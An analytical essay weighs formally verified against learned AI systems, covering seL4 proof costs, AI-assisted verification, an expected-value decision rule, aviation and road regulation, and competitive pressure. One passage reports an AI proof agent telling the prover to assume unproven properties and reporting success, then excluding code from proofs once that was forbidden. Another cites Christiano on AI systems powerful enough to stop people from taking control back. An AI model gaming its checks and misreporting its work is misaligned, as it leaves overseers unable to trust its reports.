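Even when somebody can write down a rule, proving that a program obeys it may take far more work than writing the program. The best-documented case is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. It controls access to memory and passes messages between programs, so a mistake in it can compromise everything that runs on top. Klein et al. (2014) counted 2.2 person-years to design and write seL4, and 20.5 to prove that it meets its specification, including 9 spent on general tools and libraries. They estimated that a similar new kernel would take 8 person-years including its proof, about twice what a kernel without a proof usually takes.

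Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, divides the totals by seL4's 8,700 lines of C code and gets 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line. He argues that for most systems, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of such a proof. But the proof of seL4's C code revealed 144 defects, in addition to the 16 that students and engineers had already found in that code through early use of the kernel.

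### Slower change and lower performance

Someone who changes a verified program also has to repair its proof. For seL4, this took little work when the change was local. Klein et al. describe a new system call that took a day to write and about a week to prove. But a change to how programs reply to messages took about a person-year to re-verify. It affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke properties that much of the proof relied on. Repairing proofs gets harder as programs grow. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites evidence that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves, so a statement ten times as long would need a proof about a hundred times as long.

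Slow change can also reduce performance. The verified version of seL4's fastest message-passing code took 227 processor cycles, compared with 188 for the best unverified version. Klein et al. saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster code, but nobody had done the work. They also accepted that seL4 could take about ten times longer than necessary to respond to an urgent hardware signal, because a faster design would have taken a lot of work to prove correct.

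Designed limits on learned components reduce performance by widely varying amounts. KataGo's passing rule had very little effect on its performance, while Redwood's injury filter rejected more than half of what the language model wrote. Certified robustness, a guarantee that small changes to an input can't change a classifier's answer, has substantially reduced accuracy and required a lot of computation. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had an image classifier vote over many noisy copies of each picture. On a standard set of photographs, it classified about 67% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network of the same design. It could certify correct answers for only 49% of pictures against changes no larger in total than shifting one colour value in one pixel by half its range. Each certificate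 required 100,000 noisy copies.

The largest loss is in tasks that no designed system can do well, which the bitter lesson suggests will include many valuable ones.

A verified system also has gaps. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the original proof left out about 1,200 lines of start-up and assembly code. Inc. Russia reports that the software-testing company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more flaws by testing the verified code.

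### What AI has done to the cost of proof

By 2026, AI had greatly reduced the work needed to produce proofs. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe verifying xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, in 102 days with the help of AI agents. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and was not written with verification in mind. They planned the proof in detail, and their prompts contained about three times as much text as their paper. The finished proof has 1.6 million lines, about 240 per line of code, which is ten times the ratio for seL4. A proof checker verifies it, so nobody has to read it.

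The two proofs aren't directly comparable. The xv6 proof covers more of the hardware's behaviour, but it doesn't rule out one program's secrets leaking to another, which the seL4 team did with a further proof. A kernel that never produced any output would also satisfy the main xv6 theorem, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to run the system to confirm that it produces some.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the original seL4 proof AI could have written. The system combined a fairly small language model, which suggests the next step of a proof, with conventional tools that repair bad steps and discard hopeless ones. It proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. When experts worked with it, their proof-writing effort fell by an average of 79.8%. The same saving would have cut the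 11 person-years that Klein et al. spent on proofs specific to seL4 to about 2.2, roughly the effort it took to build the kernel. However, people had already written the theorem statements, so the experiment did not measure the effort of writing specifications.

Other reported savings are larger but harder to generalise. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) estimates that AI agents reduced the human effort of producing verified security software by a factor of 20 to 40. He calls the estimate illustrative, and it rests on a single comparison of about six hours of supervision with six weeks of work by a junior developer. In *lf-lean*, the company Theorem says that translating 1,276 statements from a programming textbook into another formal language took about two person-days, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. Translation suits this approach unusually well because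 one definition of correctness, that the new version means the same as the old one, covers every statement.

Google DeepMind has used AI agents to help verify encryption code in Signal, a widely used messaging app. The agents wrote millions of lines of proof and flagged 1% of the code for people to review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the project took four weeks and covered only parts of the protocol. DeepMind did not disclose the cost.

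Even when proofs become easier to produce, people still have to decide whether the specification is right. Philipp's agents wrote a program for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, and swapped two fields in the calculation of an encryption key. Every proof passed because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The mistake appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted messages with an independent one. Ammann expects this kind of risk to matter more as AI takes over the proofs, because people will increasingly have to trust the specifications and assumptions. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) similarly argues that producing a proof now takes less effort, but that AI alone has not reduced the effort needed to trust one.

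The agents may also exploit the checking process. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove some properties, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded code from the proof in many places instead. He couldn't ban exclusions because some parts of the program need them, so a person had to review each one.

### A decision rule

Whether a designed system is worth all this depends on how much performance it gives up and how many catastrophes it prevents. Let $B_L$ and $B_D$ be what a learned and a designed system earn per use, $p_L$ and $p_D$ their chances of causing a catastrophe per use, and $C$ the cost of a catastrophe. The designed system has the higher expected value when

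$$p_L > p_D + \frac{B_L - B_D}{C}$$

Suppose the learned system earns 10 per use and the designed one 7, a catastrophic failure costs a billion, and the designed system fails this way once in ten billion uses. The designed system's expected value is $7 - 0.1 = 6.9$ per use. The learned system is worth less than that if it fails more than 3.1 times in a billion uses, because its expected losses then exceed 3.1 per use.

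By the $3/n$ rule, a company needs about 970 million trials without a failure, all representative of real use, to show with 95% confidence that the learned system's failure rate is below this threshold. A company that can't run that many trials doesn't know which system is better, even if it knows every other number in the formula.

The company also has to spread the cost of design and verification over the number of uses. A cost of 10 million adds only 0.01 per use over a billion uses, which hardly matters. Over 10 million uses it adds 1 per use, and the threshold rises to 4.1 failures in a billion. Over one million uses it adds 10 per use, which is more than the designed system earns. The company then has to choose between the learned system and no system, and it should choose no system if the learned system fails more than once in 100 million uses.

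Cheaper proofs could make the most difference here. If AI reduced the extra cost from 10 million to 500,000, a designed system with only a million uses would cost 0.5 more per use and might well be worth building.

### When expected cost misleads

The rule treats a catastrophe as a recoverable financial loss. Suppose the learned system causes an average of two catastrophes per billion uses, which is below the threshold. Over a billion uses, it earns 10 billion and has a net gain of 8 billion after those losses, compared with 6.9 billion for the designed system. But the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 86% with the learned system and 10% with the designed one.

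A large insurer might reasonably prefer the extra 1.1 billion. A company that would go bankrupt after its first catastrophe should care much more about the difference between 86% and 10%, because it would lose everything it might have earned afterwards. The same is true of a society facing a loss it couldn't recover from. In these cases, it seems better to set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe first, then compare performance only among the systems that meet it. If the limit were one in a thousand over the whole billion uses, both systems would exceed it, and the right decision would be to use neither.

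Another difficulty is that the failure rate may be unknown. Suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that the learned system fails once in a billion uses and a 10% chance that it fails 100 times in a billion. The average is 10.9 in a billion, far above the threshold, although the most likely rate is far below it. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on the 10% estimate, which is probably a guess.

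The designed system's failure rate is uncertain too. Testing whether it fails only once in ten billion uses would take about 30 billion trials, so the figure has to come from a proof and its assumptions. If there is a 1% chance that the designers overlooked something that makes the system fail 100 times in a billion, its average failure rate rises from 0.1 to about 1.1 in a billion. The learned system could then fail up to about 4.1 times in a billion and still be the better choice. The designed system's failure rate should be held to the same standard of evidence as the learned system's, even though it comes with a proof.

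### Conditions that favour each choice

The numbers in the rule are often unavailable, but a few facts about a task can indicate whether the rule would favor learning or a designed system. Learning has a strong advantage when mistakes are reversible, as in Christiano's low-stakes setting, because $C$ is then small. For example, avoiding a few bad film recommendations is not worth giving up 30% of the system's value.

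Designing a system helps little when nobody can state the safety property, as with avoiding harmful advice. A system proved to satisfy a bad definition may fail as often as a learned one. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that even with ordinary software, designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using it.

The case for learning is weaker when a system will be used in situations very different from its training, because its past performance is then a poor guide. This favors a designed system only if its proof covers the new situations. The proof of the infusion pump's dose limit still holds for an unfamiliar patient, but the braking shield's proof assumes a dry road, so it doesn't cover a wet one. When both the training data and the designers' assumptions may be wrong, keeping a person in charge could be better than either system.

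Hostile inputs strengthen the case for a designed system. A failure that random inputs trigger once in a billion uses may look acceptable, but if one user in ten million deliberately finds and triggers it, the rate rises to about 100 in a billion. At that rate, the expected loss in the example is 100 per use, ten times what the learned system earns. A proof that covers all inputs also covers an attacker's, although the attacker can still look for ways around the proof's assumptions.

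A cheap and reliable check can remove the need to choose between a learned system and a fully designed one. Suppose a designed checker costs 0.5 per use and wrongly rejects 5% of the learned system's outputs, which then earn nothing. The learned system and checker together earn $0.95 \times 10 - 0.5 = 9$ per use. If the checker also keeps the failure rate at one in ten billion, this combination is clearly better than the fully designed system. Proof checkers come close to being this cheap and reliable, but few checks on decisions in the physical world do.

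### How regulators treat aircraft and cars

Regulators have to make these decisions without knowing the failure rates, and aviation authorities have been much more cautious about learning than road authorities have. For large passenger aircraft, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which in practice means no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone can't practically show a rate that low, so authorities ask for evidence about how engineers designed the software, including which code implements each requirement. A neural network's parameters don't correspond to requirements in this way.

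The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service, and recommends starting with lower-risk uses. The 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covered only models whose parameters stay fixed after approval, and required developers to define the conditions in which a model is meant to operate. EASA's first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, published in November 2025, concentrate on systems that assist people or work alongside them.

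Fixing a learned system's parameters rules out the continued training that can make it safe in a low-stakes setting. This is sensible for an aircraft, because the first mistake might kill hundreds of people before anyone could retrain the system. But a frozen model can't adapt when conditions change, so the limits on where it may operate are important.

Road authorities allow learned systems to do much more. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In January 2026, a United Nations working party backed a draft global regulation that relies on audits, tests, a documented safety argument and monitoring on the road. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator often acts only after a problem appears. Waymo, for example, issued a software recall in December 2025 after its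 cars illegally passed stopped school buses. None of these authorities requires a proof that a car's perception system will detect every pedestrian.

The conditions above explain much of this difference. Engineers can state many safety properties of flight-control software precisely, and the existing designed software has an excellent record, so a learned replacement could add little safety. A self-driving car needs to recognise people and predict what they will do, and nobody can write rules that do this well enough. It also replaces human drivers, and road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide. Requiring a proof of safety that no company can supply would keep human drivers on the road.

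A fatal crash is irreversible for the people involved, but road authorities can correct a fleet after a small number of crashes. Relying on such corrections is reasonable as long as failures occur one at a time. It would work badly if a faulty update made thousands of cars fail on the same afternoon, or if an attacker found an input that affected all of them. For those risks, road vehicles are more like aircraft, and a designed limit that stays in place through every update would be worth more than we would estimate from the average crash rate.

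### Competition and coordination

A designed system may be worth its cost to society but not to the company deciding whether to use it. If the company in the example can lose at most 100 million before it goes bankrupt, it will ignore the other 900 million of a catastrophe's cost. It will therefore prefer the learned system unless that system fails more than about 30 times in a billion, which is ten times the threshold for society as a whole.

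Christiano has long argued that safer AI must be competitive, meaning close in cost and performance to the best AI built without the safety constraint. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he says that if delegating work to AI is far more efficient than any alternative, people who are worried about AI may have no good way to opt out. They would face a hard coordination problem, since anyone who stopped would fall behind those who continued. He adds that people who wait may lose the option altogether, because AI systems that do most of the world's work could be powerful enough to stop people from taking it back.

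Even a modest disadvantage can compound. Suppose two groups of companies start at the same size and reinvest their profits, and those using learned systems grow by 10% a year while those using designed systems grow by 7%. After 30 years, the first group will be about 2.3 times as large as the second and account for 70% of the total. This assumes that no catastrophe interrupts the growth and that nobody changes the rules, but a company under pressure from competitors might plan on those assumptions.

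In *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, Taylor thinks this view implies a strategy in which people with good aims look at how a dangerous system would gain influence, then build an equally powerful one that uses its influence well. She objects that powerful groups can coordinate, so the good ones don't have to match every move their rivals make. She also thinks power has more than one dimension. For example, people with better knowledge may have influence without gaining many resources.

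Christiano replied that he didn't assume coordination was impossible, and agreed that good coordination can substitute for technical weakness. He worried about a weak actor who would gain from open competition. That actor would join an agreement only if the others offered extremely generous terms or used force, and Christiano thought force was reasonably likely. He described alignment as a first line of defence, or a complement to approaches such as regulation.

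Regulation can change which system is competitive. If the learned system in the example fails five times in a billion and its owner has to insure against the full cost of a catastrophe, fair premiums would take 5 of the 10 it earns per use. The designed system would keep 6.9, so it would be more profitable even without a ban on the learned one. But the insurer would need to know the failure rate, and no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed most of the economy. For risks of that size, a government would have to forbid the learned system until its developer showed it was safe enough.

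Aviation shows that such rules can work. An airline can't undercut its rivals by flying passengers in an uncertified airliner, so the cost of certification falls on everyone. But aircraft are large and visible, and can be inspected wherever they land, whereas a developer can use a powerful AI model privately. A country that stays outside an agreement might also gain a great deal from doing so. ARIA judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, which is a reason not to depend on coordination alone.

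Cheaper verification could also make designed systems more competitive. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* argues that machine verification is now essential to productivity, because AI produces designs faster than people can check them. Theorem, which has a commercial interest in the claim, argues the same for software. If they are right, companies will adopt verified code without a rule or an agreement, because it lets them release AI-written programs sooner. But this would make designed systems competitive only where somebody can write a specification. For a general assistant or an AI that runs a company, the safer designed alternative is still much less capable or doesn't exist, and Christiano's concern applies in full.
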